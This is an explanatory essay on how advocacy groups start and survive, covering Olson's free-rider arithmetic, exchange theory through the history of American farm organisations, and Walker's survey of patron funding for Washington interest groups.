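# How advocacy organisations start, survive and respond to their donors, with AI safety groups as the test

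## Why advocacy groups are hard to start and keep alive

An advocacy group is an organisation that tries to change laws, government policy or public opinion without running for office itself. Examples include farmers' federations, civil rights associations and environmental lobbies. AI safety groups, which are newer, press governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems. Political scientists and sociologists have long asked how advocacy groups start and survive, and who decides what they ask for. The answers to both depend on money. When a group wins a better law, everyone the law covers benefits, including people who never contributed, so the group can't count on those people to pay. AI safety groups are a good test of the older theories because most of their money comes from a few donors and not from members.

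### Do grievances organise people?

For a while the standard American view was that groups more or less form themselves. The political scientist David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that people organise when a disturbance upsets lives they had expected to go on as before. Jack Walker's *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) sets out the sequence. An economic or political change pushes the people it affects to deal with one another, and they notice interests they have in common. If they come to care enough, they may found an association. The new association disturbs other people, who organise in response. This continues in waves until things settle down, and the next shock starts the process again.

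Truman also thought the results were reasonably fair. A manufacturer who wants a tariff is also a consumer, and perhaps a churchgoer, so an association that asks for too much starts to lose its own members. Potential groups also restrain organised ones. If the tariff went absurdly high, consumers would presumably form a lobby against it, and manufacturers limit their demands because they fear this.

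The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that ten thousand people can share an interest, know that they share it and agree on what to do, without any one of them having a reason to pay for doing it. Truman's basic mistake, in Olson's view, was to infer that members will act because their group would gain, which doesn't follow for large groups.

Olson also used history to question whether dislocation breeds associations. If it did, Britain's national unions should date from the Industrial Revolution, but they emerged in the calmer decades after 1850. American unions should have grown fastest in the slump of 1929 to 1933, yet their big growth came before and during the two world wars. This evidence is only suggestive, and Olson admits that British unions were illegal for part of the Industrial Revolution. I think the fact that some very large groups remain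 unorganised is stronger evidence than the timing of union growth.

Consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers had many grievances in the 1960s, but Olson could find no lobby in proportion to their interests. No evidence could refute a defender of Truman who replied that these were potential groups whose injuries weren't yet serious, because the same could be said of any group that fails to act.

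### The arithmetic of not paying

A benefit is collective, in Olson's sense, when nobody can practically keep any member of the group from enjoying it once it exists. A tax cut is like that for taxpayers, and a price support for farmers. The temptation to let others pay for such a benefit is the free-rider problem, and Olson worked out when it bites. A person will pay the whole cost alone only if

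F_i > C / V_g

where V_g is the value of the benefit to the whole group, C is the total cost of getting it, and F_i is the fraction of V_g that goes to person i. The derivation takes one line. The person's own gain is F_i × V_g, they come out ahead if that is more than C, and dividing both sides by V_g gives the condition.

Suppose a law would be worth $1,000,000 to 10,000 farmers, shared equally, and the campaign for it would cost $200,000. Together, the farmers would get back five dollars for every dollar spent. But the campaign costs 0.2 of the group's gain (C / V_g), and each farmer's share of that gain (F_i) is only 0.0001, so a farmer who funded the campaign alone would pay $200,000 to receive $100.

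If all 10,000 farmers split the bill evenly, each pays $20 and gets back $100. But each farmer decides only whether to add her own $20 to whatever the others give. Suppose the benefit grows in proportion to the spending, say because a bigger campaign wins a more generous subsidy. Her $20 then adds $100 of benefit, but this is spread over 10,000 farms, so she receives one cent and loses $19.99. Every other farmer is in the same position, so they all keep their money, and each ends up $80 worse off than if all had paid.

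Many laws pass or fail outright, which changes the calculation. Her $20 matters only if the campaign would have fallen short without it, and then she gains the full $100. She should pay if she thinks the chance of that is above one in five. With 9,999 other possible contributors, it's hard to see why she would think it was that high.

Olson argues that a farmer who stops paying need not fear that others will follow her, because they won't notice. When one payer in 10,000 leaves, the bill for each of the rest rises from $20 to about $20.002. A pledge that lapses unless every farmer signs would make each signature decisive, but it would also give each farmer a veto, which she could use to hold out for a bribe.

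The problem can disappear if one member gains much more than the rest or if the group is small. If one landowner takes a quarter of the gain, his share is $250,000, so he will pay the whole $200,000 himself and the other 9,999 will ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If only four farmers share the gain equally, any of them would pay alone. With ten, nobody would pay alone, because each would gain only $100,000. But if one of the ten drops out, the cost to each of the others rises from $20,000 to about $22,200, which they will certainly notice. They may all pay for fear of wrecking the campaign, or they may bargain until it collapses. Olson thought theory couldn't settle which.

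Even the rich landowner spends less on the campaign than the farmers would like. He gets a quarter of any extra benefit, so he stops when spending another dollar would bring the group less than four dollars, although the group would gain from more spending until another dollar brought it only one. A big donor to an advocacy group is in a somewhat similar position. The group may exist because of that donor, with the size and purposes that suit the donor.

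### What people join for

Large groups without such a landowner have to rely on force or side payments. Olson observes that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to draw on, so states tax. A private group can seldom do that, but it may be able to use a selective incentive, which is a reward or penalty that applies only to those who contribute, or only to those who don't.

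A pure lobby has little of that sort to offer, so Olson proposed that the big economic lobbies are by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons. American unions became stable only after they turned from politics to bargaining with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job. Many state legislatures required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association. Veterans' organisations ran clubs and dance halls for members and their guests, and lobbied for bonuses that would go to every veteran, member or not. The Democratic Party, by contrast, worked for policies whose benefits all its voters would share, and it had no national headquarters between 1924 and 1928, when more than 500 organisations kept permanent lobbies in Washington. Olson chose these cases himself, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it, but the pattern is hard to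 reconcile with Truman's view.

Somebody still has to devise the incentive and cover the losses until it works. In a 1971 appendix, Olson assigned this job to the entrepreneur, a founder who bears the early costs and offers people something in return for their support. Robert Salisbury had already based his exchange theory (1969) on that trade between founder and members. Walker later stressed the role of patrons, such as foundations and governments, who pay where members won't.

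People also get benefits other than goods and money from a group. In *Incentive Systems* (1961), Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson distinguished material benefits from solidary ones, meaning company and status, and purposive ones, meaning the satisfaction of serving a cause. A farmer might join for cheap insurance, for the monthly dinner, or because she believes family farms deserve to survive. A leader who attracts members with insurance can change the group's politics and keep most of them, but one who attracts them with a cause has much less freedom, because changing the group's aims takes away the benefit those members were getting.

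Olson noted that members with a good enough private reason to stay will do so even when they dislike the group's lobbying, and sometimes even when its leaders are corrupt. This is comfortable for leaders but a drawback of his solution to the free-rider problem, because the better the private benefit of membership, the less anyone can infer from membership numbers about what members want.

Olson's theory has difficulty explaining purposive benefits. He wrote that it was of little use for philanthropic lobbies, which speak up for people other than their own supporters. Counting the warm feeling of having given as a private reward would make the theory fit these groups, but it would also make all giving rational by definition, so no observation could refute the theory. Olson also considered that a large group might act in a utopian movement, because if the expected benefit is close to infinite,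 even a tiny share of it may be worth more than a person's contribution. The same reasoning would seem to apply to people who believe they are helping to avert an enormous catastrophe, though Olson doubted that it was the best way to understand utopian movements.

### Who decides what the group asks for

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that if a group survives, its leaders will end up running it, whatever its formal rules say. He looked mainly at socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they professed such a strong commitment to democracy. If a few people came to dominate even those parties, he reasoned, the same would probably happen in any organisation.

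Thousands of members can't negotiate or edit a newspaper together, so they hire officials. The officials learn the business, control the funds and the party press, and decide what comes up at meetings. Most members are busy and fairly grateful to them. After some years the officials are hard to replace, and because they have careers to protect, they become cautious about any aim that might put the organisation at risk. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. "Law" is too strong a word, because there are exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union where two organised parties regularly competed for office, though the book treats this as unusual and in need of explanation.

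Olson's reasoning gives another reason to expect what Michels saw, because keeping leaders in line is itself a collective benefit. Shareholders in a large company can legally dismiss its managers but seldom do, since a small shareholder who made the effort would get only a tiny share of the gain. Olson notes that most attempts to remove managers come from people who want to take over the company themselves.

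An unhappy member can leave or can complain in order to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Leaving is easy and requires no argument, but leaders learn from it only that something is wrong. They can learn what is wrong from a complaint, though making one takes time and trouble. A complaint carries more weight from someone who might leave, yet if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first and the leaders no longer hear their complaints. Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps such people in the group long enough to argue for change.

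In a group funded by dues, leaving and complaining both have some force. One farmer out of 10,000 who cancels her $20 membership makes almost no difference, but a thousand who cancel together take away a tenth of the budget. Suppose instead that a foundation pays $150,000 of the $200,000 budget and a few rich farmers pay the rest. The other farmers may still read the newsletter and be angry about it, but they have no money to withdraw, so their complaints carry no threat. The foundation can leave or complain, and if the director has no idea where else to find $150,000, a doubtful remark over lunch may be enough to influence the group. Sociologists call this kind of influence resource dependence, and it depends on how replaceable the money is at least as much as on how large the grant is.

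People who don't give money still have some power. Volunteers can stop turning up, staff can resign, and a public quarrel can embarrass a donor. Donors also can't easily leave a group if it is the only one doing the work they want done, because leaving would mean giving up on that work.

A list of grants is also not enough to show that a donor influenced a group. When a donor who likes price supports funds a group that already campaigns for them, the two agree from the start because of selection. Steering is when a group changes its aims or methods because of a donor's conditions, requests or expected reaction. Selection and steering can look identical from outside. To tell them apart, one would want to know what the group was doing before the money came and whether it later changed course because of the donor.

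### What the money may legally buy

US tax and election law also affects which donors can pay for what. Advocacy groups mostly use three legal forms. Two are named after paragraphs of the tax code, and the third, the super PAC, is a political committee that spends on elections independently of the candidates.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors' names | Tax deduction for donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
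| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | No support for or opposition to candidates | Generally private, except for donors to private foundations | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Permissible, but not as the main activity | Generally private | No |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited independent spending; no gifts to candidates | Public above $200 a year | No |

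Lobbying is defined narrowly here, roughly as asking legislators to support or oppose particular legislation, or urging the public to ask them. A charity can publish research on farm prices, or argue with a government agency about its regulations, without either counting as lobbying. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a rule vague enough to frighten cautious boards. Most public charities can instead choose a numerical limit of 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend on charitable purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, and smaller percentages after that, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1 million can therefore spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going on appeals to the public. It couldn't run the farmers' $200,000 campaign if all of it counted as lobbying.

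A 501(c)(4) could easily run it, and voters would usually not learn who had paid. Donors can also stay unnamed when a 501(c)(4) gives their money to a super PAC. The super PAC must report the gift, but its report may name only the 501(c)(4).

Private foundations, which typically hold the money of one family or company, face much tighter rules than the charities they support. A foundation that spends money on lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, owes a tax of 20 per cent of the amount, and a further 100 per cent if it fails to correct the matter in time. It can still legally support groups that lobby. It may give a public charity general support with no earmark for lobbying, and the charity may then lobby within its own limits. It may also fund the part of a project that isn't lobbying. If $40,000 of a $200,000 project is lobbying, for example, the foundation may give up to $160,000. It may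 give to a 501(c)(4) as well, but only for charitable work, and it has to monitor how the group spends the money. Many foundations find these rules too much trouble and avoid even some grants the law allows. A rich individual who gives to a 501(c)(4) gets no tax deduction but faces none of these restrictions, so a group that plans to lobby heavily has good reason to seek such donors first.

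## American farm organisations: leaders who trade services for dues

American farmers shared interests and complaints for most of a century before they had a lobby that lasted. They were the largest group in the early republic, yet Olson found no significant farm organisation from before the Civil War. Many appeared afterwards, including the Farmers' Alliances, the Agricultural Wheel and the Brothers of Freedom, but most lasted only a few years. In *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969), Robert Salisbury used the history of farm groups to argue that a new group needs somebody who can run it rather like a small business.

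### Salisbury's trade

The business starts with an entrepreneur and some capital, either the entrepreneur's own or a backer's. The capital pays for train fares, printing and the first office before any member has paid dues. The entrepreneur uses it to put together a package of benefits, then offers the package in return for dues. It can mix material, solidary and purposive benefits, the last of which Salisbury called "expressive". People join if the package is worth more to them than the dues, and leave when it no longer is. The entrepreneur has to gain as well, so the dues must bring in more than the package costs.

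Whatever is left over is profit, which the founder can spend on a salary, recruiting or lobbying. The lobbying may be for causes that the founder cares about and the members hardly notice. Lobbying therefore comes late, as it does in Olson's by-product theory, but Salisbury's version also explains why anyone would set up the service.

Ainsworth's *Lobbyists as Interest Group Entrepreneurs* (1995) points out that Salisbury concentrated on the founder's dealings with members and rival groups, and said much less about government officials. In Salisbury's account, a successful founder limits internal quarrels and holds off competitors.

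An example with invented numbers helps show why competitors matter so much. Suppose a farm group charges dues of $20 a year and gives each member advice on soil and fertiliser that costs $12 to provide and is worth $25 to the member. Each member is $5 better off for joining, and the leader keeps $8 per member, or $80,000 a year from 10,000 members. If the group cost $40,000 to start, six months of surplus repays that. After that the leader can spend the surplus on lobbying for or against price supports. A member who dislikes the lobbying will put up with it as long as it bothers her less than losing $5 would.

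Then a rival starts selling the same service for $14. A member who buys it there gets $25 of value for $14 and is $11 ahead, so she will stay in the group only if

25 − 20 + b ≥ 25 − 14, which means b ≥ 6

where b is the dollar value she puts on everything else about membership. It includes the dinners, the friends and the satisfaction of backing the cause, minus any irritation at the group's politics. The laws that the group wins add almost nothing to b, because she will enjoy them whether she stays or leaves. The $25 cancels out, so once the rival has arrived, it no longer matters how much she values the service.

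The leader could cut dues to match the rival's price of $14. Anyone who doesn't dislike the group would then have no reason to leave, but the surplus would fall to $2 a member, or $20,000 in total. Or the leader could keep dues at $20 and lose everyone whose b is below $6. The surplus would stay at $8 a member, so this earns more if more than 2,500 members remain. With 4,000 loyal members the surplus would be $32,000, and the leader might sensibly let the other 6,000 go. But the loyal members stay for the cause or each other's company, and a leader who changes the cause may lose them too.

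So a leader's freedom over policy depends on how easily members can buy the service elsewhere. That freedom matters because leaders and members may want quite different things from the trade. *The Influence and Behavior of Interest Group Leaders* (Grommet, 1975), a study of large farm groups, starts from this point. Members may join to save money by buying jointly and to get professional information, while leaders may want a salary, a chance to champion public programmes or the company of important people.

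### What the farm groups sold

Most founders of the Grange, the first farm organisation of any size, were not farmers. *The Agrarian Crusade* (Buck, 1920) lists the seven men who started it in 1867 as one fruit grower and six government clerks, though all but one came from farm families. The leading figure was Oliver Kelley, a clerk whom the Commissioner of Agriculture had sent through the southern states in 1866 to collect statistics. The book traces the whole movement to that trip, which means the government unintentionally paid for some of Kelley's preparation. Kelley and a colleague from the Post Office planned a ritual for the new society, so it offered fellowship from the start.

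The Grange spread across the plains within a few years, and its local branches set up cooperatives to save farmers money. Many of these failed because they lacked capital and people who could manage a business, according to What It Means to Be American, a history website. The Iowa Grange bought the patent for a grain harvester and built a factory, but it couldn't fill orders fast enough and went bankrupt. Other Grangers asked the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick to sell to them directly on good terms. He answered that he would gladly do without his agents if farmers would pay cash and set up the machines without expert help. Providing these savings cost more than the Grange had expected. By the 1880s the Grange was insignificant. A small membership survived, mainly for the social life, which may have lasted because it cost little to provide. The Grange has since done only quiet lobbying.

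The Farmers Union began in Texas in 1902. Living History Farm's *Ag Lobbies Washington* describes the Union's programme as higher farm incomes through marketing cooperatives and legislation. The Union lost its southern members after the First World War and nearly collapsed, then found a firmer base in the Missouri Valley from the late 1930s. Olson attributes the recovery to insurance companies that normally dealt only with members, and to the way cooperatives collected dues. A cooperative usually returns part of its profit to customers in proportion to their purchases, as a "patronage dividend". The Union's cooperatives deducted dues from this dividend, so farmers could be members without making a separate payment. The cooperatives also gave 5 per cent of their earnings to an "Educational Fund", which the Union spent on lobbying and organising.

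This is a clear example of Salisbury's surplus, but it didn't give the Union's leaders complete freedom. Crampton (1961) observed in *The National Farmers Union* that the Union had special difficulty holding together because it was both a farm lobby and a group with liberal opinions on other matters.

The Farm Bureau had a much richer backer, the government. The first farm "bureau" was a department that a chamber of commerce in Broome County, New York, set up in 1911, and there were only a handful until the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. Under that law the federal and state governments shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would fund an agent only if the county's farmers formed an association to show their interest. Agents therefore had good reason to keep an association going, since some would have lost their jobs without one. Members got technical publications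 and priority for the agent's time. In the example's terms, the government supplied the starting capital and then paid much of the $12. The county bureaus formed a national federation in 1919, and by 1921 it had 466,000 members.

Farm Bureau membership fell between 1921 and 1933, to 163,000. During those years the Bureau helped to create a powerful "farm bloc" in Congress and won laws that farmers liked, so if farmers had joined for the legislation, membership should have grown. Olson attributes the decline to the True-Howard agreement, which followed criticism of the Bureau's public subsidy as it moved into politics and business. The agreement barred county agents from recruiting members or collecting dues, and restricted how far they could work for members alone. Once other farmers could get the agent's help more easily, the dues bought less. This explanation is plausible, but farm incomes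 also fell sharply after 1920 and again after 1929, and a farmer short of cash may drop a membership even if its benefits haven't changed.

Illinois is better evidence because it can be compared with Iowa, a similar farm state. In 1925 the Illinois bureau had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's, and by 1933 it had twice as many. The Illinois bureau's lawyer, Donald Kirkpatrick, had designed a system in which the lobbying organisation held all the voting shares in a group of cooperatives and insurance companies. The casualty insurers would sell only to members or people who would join. The cooperatives traded with anyone but generally paid patronage dividends only to members, so a farmer could lose far more than the dues by staying out. The Illinois Farm Supply Company, one of these businesses, and its local affiliates had paid out over $41.5 million by 1951.

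Other states copied the plan. National membership reached 444,000 in 1940 and 1,275,000 in 1947, and stayed above 1.5 million after 1953. The comparison covers only two states, and the federation's research director, W. E. Hamilton, thought parts of Olson's account were mistaken or misleading. Still, Illinois farmers don't seem to have had any grievance that Iowa farmers lacked.

Olson adds that the Farm Bureau seems to have grown very fast when polls and elections suggested that its policies were least popular. The example predicts this for a leader whose customers can't easily go elsewhere. Olson infers that many of the customers weren't farmers, because one Illinois insurer had 337,000 policies in force, far more than the number of farmers in the state.

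The National Farmers Organization tried to do without offering services in return for dues. It advertised that it "insures your income instead of your car" and asked farmers to withhold their produce until prices rose. It had great trouble finding members, and its strikes had failed by the time Olson wrote. He said that if it succeeded without violence or selective incentives, this would tend to refute his theory.

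### Do members care about policy?

Salisbury's trade can work even if no member cares about legislation, but some members may still care. Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, looked for evidence that political benefits attract members. He modelled the decision to join as depending on a person's needs, resources, insecurity and information as well as their preferences. He compared the model with changes over time in the total membership of the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders. The model predicts that people will respond to collective benefits in threatening times, and the membership figures agreed with it.

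The reasoning draws on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argue that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Paying dues is a risk because the money is wasted if too few others pay. So a farmer who stands to lose a subsidy should be more willing to join than one who hopes for a new subsidy. Wikisum's *Hansen*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, reports that subsidies drew more members when incomes were low, which Hansen took as a sign of threat. The note-taker admits not reading the results very closely.

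Ainsworth objects that Hansen ignores the free-rider problem, and the earlier arithmetic supports the objection. Paying $20 in dues to gain a $100 subsidy is worthwhile if the payment has at least a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome. For a farmer who feels a loss twice as keenly as an equal gain, a one-in-ten chance is enough to justify paying to keep the subsidy, but in a large group her actual chance is far lower than that.

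In *The Organization of Interests* (1980), Moe argued that members have poor information and act on the difference they think their dues make, whereas Olson assumed that a farmer knows how little her dues matter. Members who overestimate that difference may pay for a collective benefit even though a well-informed person would not.

A member needn't overestimate her influence by much if a service already covers most of her dues. Suppose the dues are $20 and she could buy the same advice elsewhere for $14. She needs another $6 of benefits to stay, so she will stay if she thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that her dues will decide the fate of a law worth $100 to her. If the law protects something she already has, and losing it would matter twice as much to her as an equal gain, 3 per cent is enough. She may therefore need both the service and the cause to stay, and a leader who drops the cause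 will lose her even though she was mostly paying for advice. Leaders also have a reason to tell members that every one of them counts, since encouraging that belief costs less than supplying more advice.

According to Wikisum, Hansen thought that some members join for the politics alone, while others need both the services and the politics to join. Still others, he thought, want insurance but buy it from the Farm Bureau rather than an ordinary company because of the politics.

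It is hard to separate these motives using membership totals. In 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Act gave subsidies to farmers whether or not they belonged to the Farm Bureau. But county agents at first ran the programme, including planting limits and the size of subsidy cheques, so it was prudent to be on good terms with the agent's organisation. Membership recovered, perhaps because farmers valued the law or perhaps because they wanted the agent's favour.

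Hansen's *Gaining Access* (1991) revisits the farm lobby's rise and decline in Congress. In a passage quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation, Hansen credits the recovery to the Bureau's part in both the "passage and administration" of the Act. Southern membership rose tenfold in the late 1930s, to more than 100,000. Because both causes operated at once, the increase is weak evidence for either alone.

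Hansen gave most weight to outside subsidies in explaining how groups begin. According to Wikisum's summary, firms and government paid to start the producers' groups, with government help especially important during the First World War, and foundations later did the same for consumer and environmental groups. The Farm Bureau fits this account well, because spending on county agents rose greatly during the war and the number of county bureaus rose with it. Salisbury's entrepreneur still has a role, but outsiders supply much of the capital.

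### A law that recruited members

According to Ainsworth's history, the Grand Army of the Republic, an association of Union veterans of the American Civil War, lost many members after it gave up politics for campfires and charity in the late 1860s. It even declined to represent veterans who wanted pensions. This doesn't fit Olson's view that veterans' groups, like farm groups, attracted members with benefits other than lobbying and lobbied as a by-product.

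Many veterans wanted help with their pensions. By 1871 forty-four federal acts covered Civil War pensions, and a claimant had to prove his enlistment, his length of service and the cause of his injury. Claims often took more than five years. Private claims agents handled the paperwork for a fee that the government set. One of them, George Lemon, broke with the Grand Army over its refusal to help and formed a Pensioners' Committee with a few other agents. The committee published a newspaper, the *National Tribune*, organised petitions and warned members of Congress that it controlled a large bloc of votes.

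Their great success was the Arrears Act of 1879, which paid pensions from the date of a soldier's discharge or death rather than from the date the government accepted the claim. The average back payment was about $1,000. Applications rose from 25,000 in 1878 to 138,000 in 1880.

Ainsworth found no evidence that individual pensioners had contributed to Lemon's campaign, and competing agents also profited from the law. Lemon's own profits were still large. He submitted claims to Congress and the Pension Bureau in bundles, which lowered his cost per claim, and he bought out competitors, taking over 40,000 unprocessed claims from the largest of them. Just after the Act he made as much as $40,000 a month. Like Olson's rich landowner, he had a share of the gain that was worth more than the cost of the whole campaign.

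The Grand Army had played no part in passing the law, but it formed a political wing shortly before the president signed it. Lemon rejoined, and his newspaper also became the organisation's paper. Membership then grew from under 40,000 to over 400,000. Ainsworth argues that veterans joined to get help with their claims, not out of gratitude for the Act, because officials' dealings with members were mainly about pensions. Nobody surveyed the veterans, and men in middle age may also have wanted to see old comrades. But the lobbying clearly came before the members' money.

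This is a problem for the by-product theory as an account of how lobbying starts. Exchange theory can accommodate it if the entrepreneur can invest in a law that creates demand for the service, and can profit from something other than dues. Lemon made his money from clients. The Grand Army, which he didn't run, gained members from a campaign it hadn't paid for. The order of events also protected members, since no founder could take their dues and leave before delivering anything.

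Ainsworth takes from Moe the idea that a leader can also make money by charging outsiders for access to the members. By the 1880s politicians competed to speak at Grand Army meetings, although the Republican Party had refused to fund the organisation in the late 1860s. Selling access could also rescue the farm leader whose rival charges $14. If a seed company paid $4 a member to advertise in the newsletter, the leader could match the rival's price and still clear $6 on each member, or $60,000 in all. Two-thirds of that surplus would come from the seed company, so the leader would presumably hesitate to lobby for stricter rules on seed.

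### When any outcome fits

Exchange theory can be tested. It predicts that someone will put in capital before a group has dues to spend, and that membership will depend more on benefits that only members can get than on how aggrieved people are. It also predicts that leaders who sell a service that is hard to replace will be able to stray further from their members' opinions than leaders who sell a cause. The farm cases mostly fit these predictions, though Hansen's results suggest that threats to existing benefits also matter.

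The theory is less useful for predicting which groups get what they want from government. Wiese, in *The influence of farm interest groups in the agricultural policy-making process*, applied it to testimony from 68 groups on the 1976 agricultural appropriations and from 44 on the 1977 farm bill. It explained how lobbyists and policymakers dealt with each other, but the benefits they exchanged generally didn't explain whether the groups achieved their goals.

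A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe b directly, and an expressive benefit inferred only after seeing who joined doesn't explain why they joined. If a member stays after the rival offers the service for $14, a defender of the theory can say she valued the group's other benefits at $6 or more, and if she leaves, that she valued them at less. The defender can likewise say that the Grange survived because its fellowship was worth the dues. If the National Farmers Organization had attracted a million members without selling any insurance, the defender could have said that farmers enjoyed expressing their anger. Olson had met the same problem with charities, where a warm feeling can account for any gift.

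To avoid this, one has to identify the benefit before knowing the result. Someone who knew in 1925 what Kirkpatrick was building could have made a testable prediction that Illinois would overtake Iowa. Someone who knew the terms of the True-Howard agreement could have predicted a fall in membership without asking how farmers felt about the Bureau. Salisbury's claim about founders is easier to check, because one can ask who started a group and whether a crisis prompted it, as Jeffrey Berry later did with public interest groups in Washington.

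## Public interest groups in Washington: patrons in place of members

Public interest groups lobby for goals such as clean air or honest government, which would benefit people far beyond their own membership. They can rarely offer members anything like the Farm Bureau's insurance, so by Olson's reasoning there should be few of them. Washington had plenty by the 1970s, and Jeffrey Berry surveyed 83 of them for *On the Origins of Public Interest Groups* (1978) to learn how they began. His evidence favoured Salisbury's view that entrepreneurs start groups over Truman's view that groups form in response to disturbances. But these entrepreneurs had little to offer members in return for dues, so they needed money from other people.

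### Walker's survey

Walker asked groups about their money in a mail survey in 1980 and 1981. He wanted to cover every voluntary association in the country that was open to members and interested in national policy. No reliable list existed, so he compared several sources and chose Congressional Quarterly's *Washington Information Directory*.

He left out trade unions and business corporations because membership in them isn't entirely voluntary. He also left out groups that worked only in one state or region, as well as public interest law firms, university research centres and hundreds of other nonprofit corporations. Organisations without members have no dues to fund them, so leaving them out probably makes Washington's advocacy world look less dependent on patrons than it was.

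Questionnaires reached 913 groups, and 564 sent back usable replies. That is 61.8 per cent, but Walker's article gives the response rate as 64.8 per cent in both the abstract and the text, without explaining the difference. The higher figure would be right if only about 870 groups were eligible, or if 592 replied and some replies were unusable. It may instead be a misprint, since the article also gives 201 of the 564 groups as 36.6 per cent instead of 35.6. The archive record for the data, Walker's *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States* (1991), refers readers to his book of the same year for the full sampling design. A three-point error wouldn't affect any of his conclusions.

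Almost 80 per cent of the groups drew their members from a particular occupation or industry. Walker divided these by the sector their members worked in. Profit-sector groups included the National Soybean Producers Association and the American Dental Association, and nonprofit-sector groups included associations of counties and of fire chiefs. A smaller number of mixed groups, such as the American Hospital Association, had members from both sectors. He called the remaining fifth citizen groups, because anyone could join. These included Common Cause, which campaigns for political reform, but also some large veterans' organisations, so the category is wider than Berry's public interest groups.

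Walker also asked when each group began. The oldest occupational groups dated from the middle of the nineteenth century, and half of all the occupational groups in the survey had formed by about the end of the Second World War. Half of the citizen groups had formed only since 1960, and in the twenty years after that date their number grew twice as fast as that of the occupational groups. Olson's theory has difficulty explaining this growth, because free riding ought to hurt citizen groups most.

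### Who paid

The table gives Walker's funding figures. "Help at the start" means any outside financial assistance a group received when it began. The other columns are average shares of revenue in 1980, counting every group equally regardless of size. Members' payments include dues, publications and conference fees. The small remainder came from investments, sales, loans and similar sources.

| Type of group | Replies | Help at the start | Members' payments | Gifts from individuals | Foundations | Government | Other associations |
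|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sector | 179 | 34% | 89.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 67 | 56% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Nonprofit sector | 201 | 60% | 63.3% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| Citizen | 117 | 89% | 47.4% | 17.2% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 4.0% |

Patrons took the place of members much more in starting citizen groups than in funding them later. Nearly nine in ten citizen groups had outside help at the start, compared with a third of profit-sector groups. In 1980 patrons still supplied 42.9 per cent of the average citizen group's revenue, more than the 36.3 per cent that came from dues. But members paid slightly more than patrons once publications and conference fees are added to dues.

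Rich individuals took the most risks. Among groups that had ever received money from individuals, 42 per cent received it to start up, with no other kind of patron involved. The figure was 16 per cent for foundations and 13 per cent for government agencies. Of the groups with government support, 70 per cent received it only after they were running and had a track record.

Foundations seem to have become bolder over time. They helped to start 17 per cent of the citizen groups founded in 1945 or earlier, and 39 per cent of those founded later. But the survey included only 35 of the older groups, so the 17 per cent is six groups.

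Groups that started with money from one kind of patron tended to keep getting support from that kind. Walker measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when their rankings match perfectly. The correlation between start-up money and later support from the same kind of source was 0.44 for individuals, 0.43 for foundations and 0.37 for government.

Some of the dues that make business groups look almost self-supporting in the table are really patronage. Many employers pay their staff's membership fees, and trade associations often charge large firms far more than small ones. In the 1940s about 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers provided roughly half its money. In 1981 dues at the US Chamber of Commerce ranged from $100 to more than $75,000, and executives of the firms that paid most dominated its board. These firms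 are in much the same position as Olson's rich landowner.

Walker concluded that groups depend more on patrons than on selective incentives to start and survive. He knew that the linked associations of retired teachers and retired persons, now known as AARP, were an exception. They had grown from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 by offering older people medical insurance, tours and discounts. Hardly any other citizen group relied on such benefits. About 15 per cent of citizen groups offered insurance, and over a third of those considered it unimportant. On average, citizen groups earned about 1 per cent of their revenue from insurance commissions and direct services to individuals.

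These figures measure what groups offered and earned, not how many members would have left if the benefits had stopped. A cheap magazine might keep members who wouldn't pay for the cause alone, and groups of every type ranked publications among their most important benefits. But because every type of group had publications, they can't explain why citizen groups in particular were multiplying.

Walker's most vivid case is Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group that started in 1959 as an affiliate of a small socialist organisation. About 150 activists met to adopt its manifesto in 1962. By 1966 it had over 20,000 dues-paying members and more than 300 full-time organisers in poor city neighbourhoods. Its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers, supplemented by dues and gifts. As the group turned towards revolution, the union stopped paying, and the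 staff and central office collapsed almost at once. The members evidently couldn't or wouldn't replace the union's money. But the factions were already fighting before the grants stopped, so the group might have broken up anyway.

A patron can also drive members away. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967 after the public learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had funded it for years.

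### Whose idea was it?

Besides arguing that patrons fund groups, Walker wrote that most groups of the period had come into being "at the bidding of the patrons themselves". His main evidence was timing. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in his survey had formed after 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Groups also formed in clusters after new laws on education, transport and the environment. The timing suggests that laws encourage groups, as the Arrears Act did for the Grand Army of the Republic, but it doesn't show who thought of starting any particular group.

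Nownes and Neeley surveyed 60 founders of national public interest groups for *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996). Their companion article, *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996), rejects any strong version of Walker's argument. Many groups did form at a patron's urging, but most formed because an independent entrepreneur decided to start one.

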